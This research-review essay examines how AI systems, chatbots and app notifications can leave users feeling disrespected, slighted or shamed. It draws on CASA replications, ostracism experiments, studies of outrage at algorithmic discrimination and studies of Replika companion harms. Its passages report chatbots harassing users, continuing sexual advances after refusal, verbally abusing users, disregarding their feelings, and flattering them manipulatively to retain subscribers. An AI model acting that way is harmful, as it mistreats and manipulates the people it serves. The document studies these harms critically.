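Even if the way users feel treated has moral weight, the most easily offended user need not decide how a system should behave. The philosopher Andrew Sneddon argues that people already give claims of offence more credence than they deserve. The law applies a general standard rather than deferring to the most sensitive person. The American Law Institute's draft on intentional torts (2015) requires offence to "a reasonable sense of dignity", so a cinema-goer can't sue a stranger for tapping their shoulder and politely asking them to turn off their phone.

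Alberts and colleagues can reply that feeling disrespected is a reason to look into what happened but doesn't settle whether the system did anything wrong. The duties they set out describe behaviour, so a user who complains should be able to point to something the agent did. In an example from Simester and von Hirsch, an interracial couple hold hands in a park where local convention forbids it. Many onlookers may be upset, but the couple have done nothing offensive. Similarly, a user who feels insulted because an assistant recommends a doctor of another race has no claim on its developers.

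A second reply is that software can make exceptions more easily than the law can. A criminal prohibition restricts everyone, so Feinberg has good reason to discount unusual sensitivities. An assistant can stop using one customer's first name without changing how it addresses anybody else. It can't predict every sensitivity, but once the customer objects, it is in a position like that of the birthday party guest who knew that the host hated orange. Continuing to use the first name would then be inconsiderate, even if most people like being called by theirs.

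General standards can also be unfair to people who differ from the average. *Offensive Conduct*, a study of when the law may regulate such behaviour, criticises the legal idea of a "standard person" for neglecting the interests of groups with natural or socially created vulnerabilities. Someone who has spent years being patronised for using a wheelchair may react strongly to a chatbot's pity, and it would be odd to discount that reaction because most users lack that experience.

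These replies answer most of the objection, but accommodating people has drawbacks too. Simpson argues that legal regulation of offence can encourage people to take offence more readily. An assistant that apologised profusely for every awkward phrase might also teach its users to look for slights. Simpson's argument is about law and is partly conjecture, so the effect may not carry over to assistants, but it gives developers a reason to make small corrections without fuss.

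### What about disrespect that nobody notices?

Offence in Feinberg's sense has to be felt, but people can be harmed without knowing it, so an approach based on how users feel treated can miss some harms. For example, a financial assistant might give men detailed explanations and women simple, cheerful ones. Each woman sees only her own answers and finds them friendly, so none of them complains. Or a companion chatbot might praise a lonely user's every opinion because its developers have found that praise keeps people subscribed. The user feels capable and valued, and would probably give the chatbot a top rating.

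Some people also don't object because they have learned to expect little. *What's a Woman Worth? What's Life Worth? Without Self-Respect?* describes recognition self-respect as partly an unwillingness to be treated as less than a person. Someone who lacks it may accept condescension as normal. Seymour and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone has the same expectations of respect, because marginalised groups have often had to show more respect than they received. If developers relied on complaints, they might hear least from the users treated worst.

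Alberts and colleagues partly answer this, because an agent can break several of the duties they describe without the user noticing. The financial assistant doesn't give women the same individual attention, and the companion chatbot manipulates its user. An unmet psychological need can also harm people before they understand the cause. The women, for example, may gradually come to believe that investing is too difficult for them.

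The companion chatbot is harder for them to explain, because their duties are to affirm a person's *sense* of competence and self-worth, and flattery can do that very well. They could say that the user will end up worse off, perhaps after acting on an opinion that the chatbot should have questioned. But even if that doesn't happen, the developers would still be treating the user as a source of income to keep content. A Kantian can object to this even if it does no damage, and so can Babushkina, since the developers' attitude is disrespectful whether or not the user finds out. So it seems unwise to base respect entirely on psychological effects. Those effects explain much of why disrespect matters, but people also have a claim to honest treatment that doesn't depend on how they feel about it.

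## Do people take a machine's treatment personally?

If resentment is a response to ill will, as Strawson thought, someone who knows a machine has no will should find its insults easier to bear. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1990s, often by treating all participants the same way but telling some that a person was responsible and others that a computer was. People seem to feel about as bad when a computer leaves them out of a game as when other people do. But they make less effort to please a computer, and they are often less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

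### Politeness to a desktop computer

People are usually kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported that students were likewise kinder about a computer's work when that computer asked for their opinion. Their experiment became a founding study for the theory Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to machines that give social cues.

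*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment from the original scripts. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a screen, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then took a multiple-choice test. The computer told every student that the same eight of their twelve answers were correct, and after each question it displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "warm".

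In the original study, ten students entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten used an identical computer in another room, and ten used pencil and paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The reported statistics imply a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Ratings entered on the same computer also varied less among students. Nass's team took this as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than polite ones.

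The students had little reason to think of the computer as a person. It had no face or voice, expressed no emotions and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". All the students used computers every day. When the researchers asked afterwards, the students denied having been polite to it, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of what health apps can borrow from human relationships.

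Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved in richly social ways, so people developed automatic reactions to social behaviour and have had no time to develop different ones for machines. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. If they were right, knowing that a chatbot is a program would do little to protect anyone from its rudeness. Years of experience with chatbots would do little either, since Reeves and Nass thought that everybody reacts this way.

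Heyselaar did not find the effect. Among 132 participants in the Netherlands in 2022, ratings averaged 5.7 both in the group that gave them on the same computer and in the group that used the other one (d = −0.03, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). The spread of ratings was also similar in both groups. A sample this size would probably have revealed a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

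Heyselaar attributes the effect to novelty. The students of 1994 mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that chatted about their performance was new to them. Other studies fit this idea, including one in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. Heyselaar suggests that people may also stop responding socially to today's chatbots and robots once they get used to them.

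The novelty explanation doesn't fit all the evidence well. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel but Amazon's Alexa as novel, and it is hard to see how anyone could have sorted them that way without knowing the results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Leichtmann and Nitsch looked for the same kind of politeness towards robots in 2020 and didn't find it, even though few people were used to talking to robots then. A simpler possibility is that the original study, with ten students in each group, greatly overestimated the effect.

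However, Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite on both computers. People now expect devices to share data, so participants may have assumed that the first computer would receive whatever they typed into the second. The averages are compatible with this, since both groups in 2022 gave ratings like those of the polite group in 1994. But the participants came from different countries and generations, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

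Even if the original result were reliable, it would be indirect evidence about social-interactional harm. It concerns how people treat a computer, and someone could be polite to a machine out of habit without minding how the machine treats them. Heyselaar's result is just as indirect. The experimenters had also removed social cues from the computer, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that calls itself "I" and asks how the user's day went.

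### Left out by a computer

Experiments on ostracism address this question more directly, because they measure how people feel when others ignore them. Most use Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch between a participant and two or more other characters. Participants generally think other people control these characters, but a program does. In the exclusion version, the characters stop throwing the ball to the participant after two initial tosses. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies, reports that more than 19,500 people had played the game for research.

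According to *Excluded by Robots* (2021), exclusion typically worsens people's mood and lowers their ratings of four psychological needs: belonging, control, self-esteem and the sense that one's existence is meaningful. The paper extended this idea to people in the company of two non-humanoid robots. The four needs partly overlap with the basic psychological needs of self-determination theory. Researchers measure them just after a short game, so a low score means that someone felt bad for a while and doesn't show that the game did any lasting damage.

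Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go*, tried to make ostracism so trivial that it would no longer bother anyone. In their first study, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer. Being left out lowered their ratings of the four needs about as much as it did for participants who thought real people were ignoring them.

In the second study, they told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script. These participants had no reason to think anybody had chosen to exclude them, yet they found the game similarly unpleasant. Zadro and her colleagues concluded that people have a "very primitive and automatic" sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion. People probably inherited this sensitivity from ancestors for whom losing the group was dangerous, although a ball-game experiment can't establish this.

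Some of the result may have little to do with feeling slighted. A player who never gets the ball has no control over the game, and can report this without taking it personally. They are also likely to be bored, which may lower their other ratings. These explanations work less well for self-esteem, because an idle player has no obvious reason to think less of themselves. Participants could also have felt slighted by the researchers, who invited them to a game and then gave them nothing to do.

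*Beyond Attention* (2025) describes an experiment on how much a robot has to exclude people before they feel excluded. The robot's behaviour made people feel excluded, which left their psychological needs less fulfilled but didn't automatically spoil their mood. The study also discusses where a person stands as a risk factor, so someone may really feel ignored just because of their position.

People also object when machines are treated unfairly. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes a Cyberball experiment at Imperial College London in which participants sympathised with AI players that others had left out, and protected them. This suggests that the norm of giving everyone a turn is strong enough that people apply it to software. But they may simply dislike unfair games, without supposing that the software feels anything.

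### Rejected by a computer

Software does screen job applicants. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) invited 40 psychology students to a mock job interview over an audio link. They told half of the students that the interviewer was a person and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program. All the students heard the same ten recorded questions, in a man's voice that the researchers had distorted so that it could pass for either. At the end, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the job, which the researchers had decided beforehand.

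Students who got the job were more excited and curious afterwards than students who didn't, and they thought the interviewer was more likeable. This was true whether they believed the interviewer was a human or a computer. The researchers found no difference between the human and computer conditions in any of the emotions students reported.

The study is too weak to show that rejection by a computer hurts as much as rejection by a person. Each combination of interviewer and verdict had only about ten students. Rejection also didn't make them detectably sadder or angrier than acceptance did, perhaps because the job wasn't real and they cared little about losing it. On average, sadness and anger rose slightly after a rejection among students who believed their interviewer was human and fell slightly among those who believed it was a computer, but with so few students, this difference could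 easily be chance.

The students did behave differently, however. A hidden camera filmed the interviews, and two judges recorded each student's behaviour during each question without knowing whether the student thought the interviewer was a human or a computer. Students smiled during 13% of the questions from the "human" and 8% of those from the "computer". They filled silences during 47% of the "human" interviewer's questions and 28% of the "computer" interviewer's. Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as impression management, meaning that the students worked harder to engage or appease a person than a program.

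The students seem to have smiled out of habit, as people do on the phone, and the habit was weaker when they thought nobody was on the other end. They can't have been smiling to get the job, because they thought the interview was an audio call and that they were alone in the room.

This is a modest sign that people feel less judged by machines, which may make it easier to speak to them. Someone who has to ask a basic question about debt or describe an embarrassing symptom might be glad of a listener they don't have to impress. But the machine's answer may be no easier to hear. The students knew that the computer would evaluate them and could turn them down, and although they put on less of a performance for it, they weren't noticeably less disappointed by its decision.

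Students whom the computer rejected also rated it as slightly less intelligent and less objective, though the difference was not statistically significant. Rating it lower would make sense as a way to discount the rejection, as people also do when they decide that an interviewer who rejected them was foolish.

### Less outrage at algorithms

Anger seems to depend more on who is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked Americans to read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, in which applicants were rated from one to five stars and women systematically got lower ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated the applicants, and others read that a self-learning algorithm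 had.

The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100. The first two rows come from a study of 230 people and the others from a study of 770.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It or they discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| It or they were objective | 51 | 25 |
| It or they were motivated by prejudice | 59 | 75 |
| It or they intended not to hire women | 54 | 75 |
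| The participant's own outrage | 61 | 73 |

The difference in outrage was small to medium (d = 0.42). It disappeared when the researchers controlled for how prejudiced participants thought the algorithm or the specialist was, which suggests that the algorithm provoked less outrage because people saw it as less prejudiced. Outrage at the algorithm was still high, at 61 out of 100, and participants didn't regard it as free of prejudice.

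The first 240 people in the larger study showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after seeing a result can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the change publicly, and the findings held after a statistical correction. They found the same pattern in five further studies of discrimination by sex, race or age. The effect ranged from 0.80 in a sample of 122 people to 0.26 in a sample of 1,503 people in the UK. The largest of these samples is the most informative, so the true difference is probably fairly small.

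The later paper *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite about prejudice. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a disagreement between rival laboratories can't explain the conflict. The results may differ because the scenarios did, or because people had heard more about biased algorithms by then. If people come to see algorithms as prejudiced, they may also become as angry with them as with humans.

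A more important limitation here is that the participants were onlookers, and none of them had lost a job. An engineer who gets one star might be calmer about an algorithm than about a sexist manager, but she might also be too upset about the job to care which was responsible. Ratings of outrage also don't measure humiliation, which she could feel without being angry with anyone.

### How a slight can hurt without a judge

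These findings conflict less than they seem to, because outrage and hurt have different causes. Outrage is a judgement on whoever did something, so it makes sense that people feel less of it when they see less prejudice behind the act. Being left out can hurt before the person has considered why it happened, and in Simpson's terms that offence is raw and not yet processed.

Suppose the engineer learns that an algorithm gave her one star. She may wonder whether she is a one-star engineer, even though she doesn't think the algorithm dislikes women or thinks anything at all. She only has to suspect that the rating is right, and she may find it harder to dismiss than a manager's opinion. If a manager with a reputation for sexism had rated her, she could have blamed his sexism. Participants in Bigman and colleagues' study saw algorithms as more objective, so an algorithm's low rating might hurt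 her confidence more even as it makes her less angry. This remains a conjecture, because Aharoni and Fridlund's rejected students leaned slightly toward doubting the computer's objectivity.

A remark can also hurt because of what the words usually mean between people. An adult who hears "Good girl!" from a voice assistant knows the phrase as something people say to children and dogs, and can feel belittled before remembering that the assistant has no opinion of her. Some users take a notification personally even though they know it is scripted, just as people cry at films even though they know the characters aren't real.

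Social-interactional harm requires only that some people, in some exchanges, experience a system as treating them badly. The ostracism studies support this, even for players who believed that the computer was following a script. The case for such harm therefore doesn't depend on the original Computers Are Social Actors theory, in which Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone responds socially to computers, automatically and regardless of experience. Heyselaar's result is strong evidence against a claim that broad.

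Knowing that they dealt with a machine probably helps people calm down afterwards, but it may also make them less likely to seek redress. In another of their studies, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee. If customers react to insults in the same way, a company with a condescending chatbot could receive fewer complaints than one with a condescending receptionist, even if both leave people feeling equally belittled.

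## Why do these harms grow as interfaces take on social roles?

Suppose Tom has quarrelled with his brother and put off phoning him three times. He then gets the message "You seem to be avoiding this again."

If the line comes from his calendar, Tom will probably assume that the software shows it whenever someone moves an entry three times. He may find the wording cheeky, but he can blame whoever wrote it and carry on with his evening.

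The remark sounds different if an assistant called Ava says it aloud while he is cooking. Because Ava has a name and a voice and has spoken unprompted, it seems to have been watching him put off the call. The remark also seems presumptuous, because a human assistant would normally remind him to phone without commenting on his motives.

A therapy bot has more licence than the calendar to make this comment, because noticing avoidance is part of a therapist's job, and Tom might find it useful. But the comment can also hurt him more, because it sounds like an expert's verdict on him. If he told the bot last week that he had decided not to phone because his brother gets violent when drunk, it also sounds as if the bot wasn't listening.

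Alberts and colleagues give four reasons for such differences. Social cues, such as a name, lead people to expect humanlike behaviour. Signs of agency, such as starting a conversation, make the system's actions look intended. A role such as friend or therapist brings its own norms, which the system can break. And if the system has learned about someone over time, a lapse can look like neglect. They did not test this explanation, so the evidence comes from studies of its separate parts.

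### Social cues raise expectations

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who use a chatty voice assistant may come to expect real understanding from it, and feel let down when repeated use exposes its limits. It also cites newer research suggesting that people adjust how socially they behave to a technology's cues, rather than following one script with every machine. This claim is more modest than the Computers Are Social Actors theory, and it fits better with Heyselaar's failure to find politeness towards a plain desktop computer.

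The most detailed numbers come from customer service. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed 461,689 chats between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated 34,639 of the chats. Those who used angry words tended to be less satisfied if they also called the chatbot by its name. There was no significant difference among customers who showed no anger. Using the name is a rough measure of whether someone treated the chatbot as a person, since an angry customer might also use it sarcastically.

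The researchers then ran experiments in which people imagined contacting a company about a camera they needed for a trip. Some read a version with infuriating details, such as a long wait on hold. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot that had a face and called itself "I". Both chatbots gave the same service. The table shows how the angry participants responded.

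| What angry participants rated | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5 stars) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy the camera (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

The rows come from three experiments, which had 197, 365 and 171 participants. Giving the chatbot a face and a name hurt the company's reputation only when the chat left the problem unsolved. The face and name made no significant difference to participants who had read the calmer story, and those who had read a sad one were more satisfied with the humanlike chatbot than with the plain one (2.53 stars against 1.90).

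Crolic and colleagues attribute the negative effect of a chatbot's humanlike features to disappointed expectations. In one experiment, people expected more of Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, than of the plain one before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two chatbots' performance about equally. In another, with 302 people, the chatbot warned some participants not to expect much because it was just a bot. The warning removed the difference in expectations, and the negative effect of Jamie's humanlike features also faded. Participants hadn't mistaken Jamie for a person, since those who were asked, in one experiment, were fairly sure they had been talking to a machine.

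The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of studies. Several of the main differences only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis didn't establish that high expectations did more damage among angry participants than calm ones. Participants also rated the service and the company, not how the chatbot had treated them, so low ratings could reflect disappointment in Jamie rather than feeling insulted.

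### Speaking first makes behaviour look intended

When a colleague offers help unasked, the person receiving the offer may wonder what the colleague thinks of their work, whereas someone who asks for help has already decided that they need it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether people react the same way to AI. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the worker requested help, while in others a message popped up offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

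Taylor's help was much more threatening when unrequested (2.83 on average) than when requested (1.83). The difference for ChatGPT was only a third as large (2.70 against 2.37). ChatGPT's unrequested offer was no more threatening than Taylor's, but people found asking ChatGPT for help more threatening than asking Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that accepting help from colleagues is less awkward because colleagues expect to return favours, and that this doesn't apply to a program.

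In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI tool in PowerPoint. Threat averaged 2.47 when they had requested its help, 2.93 when it offered to help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it went ahead and drafted the presentation. Asking permission didn't make unrequested help less threatening, perhaps because the offer already implied that they needed it. But the workers only imagined the assistant, and they were asked about self-doubt, not about whether the assistant meant anything by its offer.

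Accounts of real devices come closer to that point. Monsurrò, Querci and colleagues (2026), in *The negative social roles of virtual conversational agents in consumer interactions*, collected 131 bad experiences with voice assistants and customer service chatbots from 110 European master's students. About a quarter had happened to someone the student knew. The researchers sorted them into five roles:

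- An annoying acquaintance isn't clever enough to do what the user wants.
- An enemy behaves unpredictably and seems to sabotage the user.
- A stalker listens or acts without permission.
- A diminishing partner leaves the user feeling lazy, less able or replaceable.
- A dealer makes the user dependent and draws them away from other people.

One student's father praised his voice assistant until it began dialling numbers nobody had asked for, and then he switched it off. The researchers classed this as the behaviour of an enemy. Enemies could provoke anger, while an assistant that failed to understand a complicated question caused only mild irritation. The software was working badly in both cases, but people minded more when the fault resembled malice.

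The researchers chose the labels, so the students may not have thought of their devices in quite these terms. The survey also asked for an episode typical of a negative relationship, which encourages people to write about a device as if it were a person.

People don't always resent a system that takes the initiative. In *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' attitudes to love between humans and AI, users complained that companions were too passive and left them to lead every conversation. Someone might want an AI partner to start conversations but resent office software that does the same.

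### A role brings its own norms

A search engine does nothing wrong by ignoring someone's sadness, but a friend who ignored it would seem cold. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems that take on human roles, arguing that what counts as uncooperative often depends on the relationship. If so, the same reply should offend people more when it comes from a system they treat as a friend.

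Companion chatbots have the most social role of any common system. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They identified harmful chatbot behaviour in about 29% of the excerpts and sorted it into six categories.

| Category | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|
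| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Some of these aren't social-interactional harms. For example, Replika made a factual error when it told a user that the French Open was a golf tournament. But harassment includes sexual advances that continued after the user refused them, which made up 16.3% of all harmful instances. Verbal abuse and hate consists of direct abuse (6.4%), such as "You're a failure", and bigoted opinions (3%).

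Relational transgression means breaking the rules of a relationship. About half of these cases were disregard, in which Replika dismissed or ignored what the user felt or needed. Disregard made up 13.2% of the harmful instances in this collection, about twice the share of direct abuse. In one excerpt, a user said that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to get back to work. The user was furious, though a calendar could display the same remark without upsetting anyone.

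The remaining transgressions were control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%) and infidelity (3%). Users can feel cheated on only by a system they relate to as a partner. One user felt deeply hurt after Replika described having sex with others and added that it had been worth it.

However, according to *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), users are unsure whether human norms such as loyalty and exclusivity apply to an AI partner, because such relationships have no established conventions. This uncertainty may protect some people, who can decide that a chatbot's "affair" is meaningless. Others may feel betrayed and also foolish for feeling that way.

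Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, studied what people do after a companion offends them. They analysed 146 public posts about conflicts that users considered harmful, leaving out disagreements that were part of a game. The complaints included discriminatory remarks, attempts at control and failures of emotional support. The researchers then watched how 22 experienced users handled conflict scenarios over a week with Minion, a browser extension that suggests replies ranging from gentle persuasion to setting a firm boundary.

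Participants tended to explain themselves first and get tougher later, much as they might with a person. But Xiao and colleagues point out that a companion can't do its share to maintain boundaries. It may forget or override a limit the user has set, and it will apologise on request without anyone becoming accountable. Participants found it draining to keep restating the same boundary. One advantage for users is that they can be blunt with a companion because it won't hold a grudge.

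### What forum posts can show

These studies are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but they can't establish how common each kind is. Users chose which excerpts to post, and a conversation that shocked or amused them was more likely to end up on Reddit than a dull one. Some had provoked the chatbot on purpose, as in a popular challenge where users handed Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. The 25.9% figure is therefore relational transgression's share of the harmful behaviour in the excerpts users posted, not the share of conversations in which Replika mistreats someone. Xiao and colleagues selected their 146 posts because each described a conflict, so those posts can't give a rate either.

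Selection probably also distorts the mix of harms. Users may be more likely to share a screenshot of a companion saying "You're worthless" than to post about one that is regularly but faintly patronising. Covert slights could therefore be more common than the forum suggests.

The counting method adds some uncertainty. Human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 23%. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the rest, and the overall figure came to 29%, so the model may have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the humans did. The data also end in March 2023, and today's much more capable models may insult people less often.

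### Memory can make a lapse look like neglect

Being forgotten by another person can hurt. *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, a description of a research project, proposes that forgetting signals that someone is unimportant. That is a reasonable inference, because people remember better what they pay attention to. According to The Conversation's *How often do people forget things about one another?*, people who kept diaries for the research recorded being forgotten about seven times in two weeks, and the lapses most often concerned personal details. Ray, one of the psychologists, explains in the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it* that people usually make excuses for whoever forgot them. Each lapse tends to have a small but measurable harmful effect.

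Memory makes it possible for a chatbot to neglect a particular user, partly because it makes the chatbot seem more like a person. Interviewees in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) named memory as one reason companions felt more personal than general chatbots, and one compared ChatGPT to a "very intelligent box". They gradually told their companions more, and the more people confide in a system, the more it can forget.

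*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people over several sessions with an AI system. After the system failed to remember things, one participant stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice instead. This may be a sensible way to avoid further hurt, because forgetting is only an inconvenience in a practice tool.

In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) argue that bugs such as lost memory hurt users emotionally. They examined 14,081 posts and comments about Replika from 2017 to 2020, and half contained intimate language such as "I love" or "best friend". But intimate language was one of the categories they searched for, and a user might write "I love" about the app's new design. The average tone was slightly positive in every category of error, including lost progress. The posts also come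 from the same forum that Zhang and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

An AI companion can also offend users by bringing up what it remembers about them. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users about what their companions remembered. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days before. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded the user not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," this user complained. In another case, a companion abandoned a life-or-death fight in a role-play to soothe the user's fear of thunder.

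In these cases, the companions' facts were accurate, but they treated something that was once true of the user as proof of what the user wanted now. Interviewees liked being remembered when the reminder continued something they had shared, as when a companion asked whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet. Tom's therapy bot could therefore hurt him by forgetting why he decided not to phone his brother, or by bringing it up at a birthday party.

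### What has changed since 2024

Some AI systems now act without being asked. In 2025, Harari and Amir described proactive AI help as widespread at work, where assistants complete sentences, write code unprompted and suggest follow-up actions during meetings. Some AI companions message their users first, and one person whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had turned this off. Alberts and colleagues wrote in 2024 that agents based on language models weren't yet full social actors, because they didn't start conversations at times of their choosing or push goals of their own, but that description may no longer hold.

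With long-term memory, developers have to decide whether a chatbot should mention a fact, whereas before they worried mainly about whether it could recall one. Guo and colleagues wrote a procedure called Reconsider, which instructs a model to check, among other things, whether a memory is still valid and whether the user would permit its use. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first.

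Two language models acting as judges compared 400 pairs of replies, each with one reply written using the Reconsider procedure and one without it. They preferred the Reconsider replies by 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models, and no users of AI companions rated the replies, so it remains uncertain whether people would feel better treated.

It is also unclear how often a system should ask permission. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted a companion to ask before using a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete stored memories. Constant requests would interrupt the conversation, and in Harari and Amir's experiment, offering help and waiting for permission was no less threatening than helping without it. Harari and Amir suggest letting users decide in advance how much initiative a system may take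 on each task, so Tom could let Ava remind him about the bins but not about his brother.

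## What do people object to in systems that remind them?

In studies of notifications, fitness apps and AI assistants, people complain about reminders that come at a bad moment, pressure them, or sound like a judgment on how they live. They seldom object to the idea of a reminder, and people often set reminders up themselves.

### A week of annoying notifications

For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts and colleagues surveyed 80 adult smartphone users in August 2022, including the climber who had reached 73% of a step goal. Most were in the UK, Canada and Ireland. The researchers asked respondents whether the tone or phrasing of a notification had ever annoyed them, and whether other automated systems, such as chatbots and self-checkout machines, had ever done so. Respondents gave 84 examples of notifications and 62 of other systems.

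Eleven of the respondents, including the climber, then kept diaries of the notifications that bothered them. They turned on notifications for every app except email and personal messaging, and suggested how to improve each message they recorded. They made 125 entries in total, ranging from none to 24 per person. The researchers also interviewed all eleven and held online workshops, where small groups discussed how systems such as a chatbot therapist or a robot companion for elderly people should speak.

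The complaints were sorted into seven themes. Four are social dark patterns, which use social cues to manipulate users, for instance by making them feel guilty. The other three are social anti-patterns, in which poorly designed social cues offend users unintentionally.

| Type | What people objected to | Survey respondents | Diary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pattern | Being pushy | 26% | 20% |
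| Dark pattern | Playing on emotions | 21% | 10% |
| Dark pattern | Mothering | 8% | 5% |
| Dark pattern | Passive aggression | 6% | 0% |
| Anti-pattern | Insensitivity to context | 50% | 30% |
| Anti-pattern | Obviously faking care or understanding | 39% | 15% |
| Anti-pattern | Wrong tone for the relationship | 35% | 22% |

Systems seem pushy when they give orders, use capital letters or repeat themselves, but quite mild wording can seem pushy too. Duolingo, a language-learning app, reminded one participant to practise French and asked if they had three minutes. The participant disliked the sense of obligation this created.

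Some apps play on users' emotions by telling them how much the app will miss them or trying to make them feel bad for staying away. All the participants knew that a person had scripted these messages, but the messages could still affect them. One respondent felt sad about "hurting" an app and resented it, because they wanted to be able to ignore their phone. Another said they might refuse an app's request out of spite.

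The researchers use "mothering" to mean excessive parental concern. One respondent's phone reminded them that bedtime was approaching and that they should wind down. They found this dictatorial, and felt bad about not being ready for bed even when they weren't sleepy or were out having fun. Passive aggression was the rarest complaint, and nobody recorded it in the diaries. One survey respondent quoted a Duolingo message in which a character called Lily says that Duo, another character, feels ignored and has sent her instead.

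The bedtime reminder is an awkward example of a dark pattern, since its designer presumably wanted people to sleep well. Alberts and colleagues define dark patterns without regard to intention, because a well-meant prompt can still work by shaming people. But they also say that anti-patterns upset users in ways designers failed to anticipate, so the reminder could equally be an anti-pattern. A designer may be able to fix it without deciding which it is.

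People complained most often about context. One participant, who used to drink more than they liked, got a notification at three in the afternoon about ordering alcoholic drinks. A self-checkout machine wrongly detected a problem and kept telling a shopper to remove an item, as if accusing them of stealing. Complaints about tone included unearned pet names and a checkout so loud that one shopper felt treated as if they had a hearing problem. People also objected to faked care, often in the form of a friendly question, such as whether the user was having a good day, that obviously went to everyone who opened the app.

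### What a small study can show

The percentages in the table don't show how often reminders offend people, because Alberts and colleagues asked only about bad experiences, not about notifications that participants liked or hardly noticed. The diary keepers also had to turn on notifications that they might have switched off for good reason. One person's 24 entries made up nearly a fifth of the diary. The two columns count different things, because a survey respondent could describe several experiences with different machines, while a diary entry concerned a single notification.

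The study is better evidence of what people dislike and why. Six of the seven complaints appeared in both the diaries and the survey, so they aren't just stories people remembered because they were unusual. The sample had no children and hardly anyone over 60, and everyone lived in a mainly English-speaking country, so the study may well have missed complaints from other groups.

The diaries also suggest how small irritations accumulate. Seven of the eleven participants recorded at least one irritation on every day they took part. Alberts opens her thesis with a fictional woman, Sam, who hears from a therapy chatbot, a meditation app and a language app one morning before she has made a hot drink. On the bus, she wonders "how she has managed to disappoint all of them". Each app's designers see only their own messages, which may look harmless.

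### Fitness apps and shame

Diet and exercise apps send reminders about things many people already feel guilty about. In *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) collected 58,881 posts on X, formerly Twitter, about five of the highest-earning fitness apps. They kept the 13,799 that contained negative language, used a statistical model to group these into ten topics, and read 20 typical posts from each.

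More than half the posts were about MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter that reminds users to log their meals. One user ignored a reminder to log dinner because they were ashamed that they had eaten Domino's. Another logged a banana and was furious to get a warning about sugar. A third user was three days short of logging meals for 100 days in a row when they missed a day and the count went back to zero.

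A request to log dinner stings, even though nothing in it is rude, because the user has to admit what they ate. So softer wording would probably help less than letting users skip an entry without losing anything.

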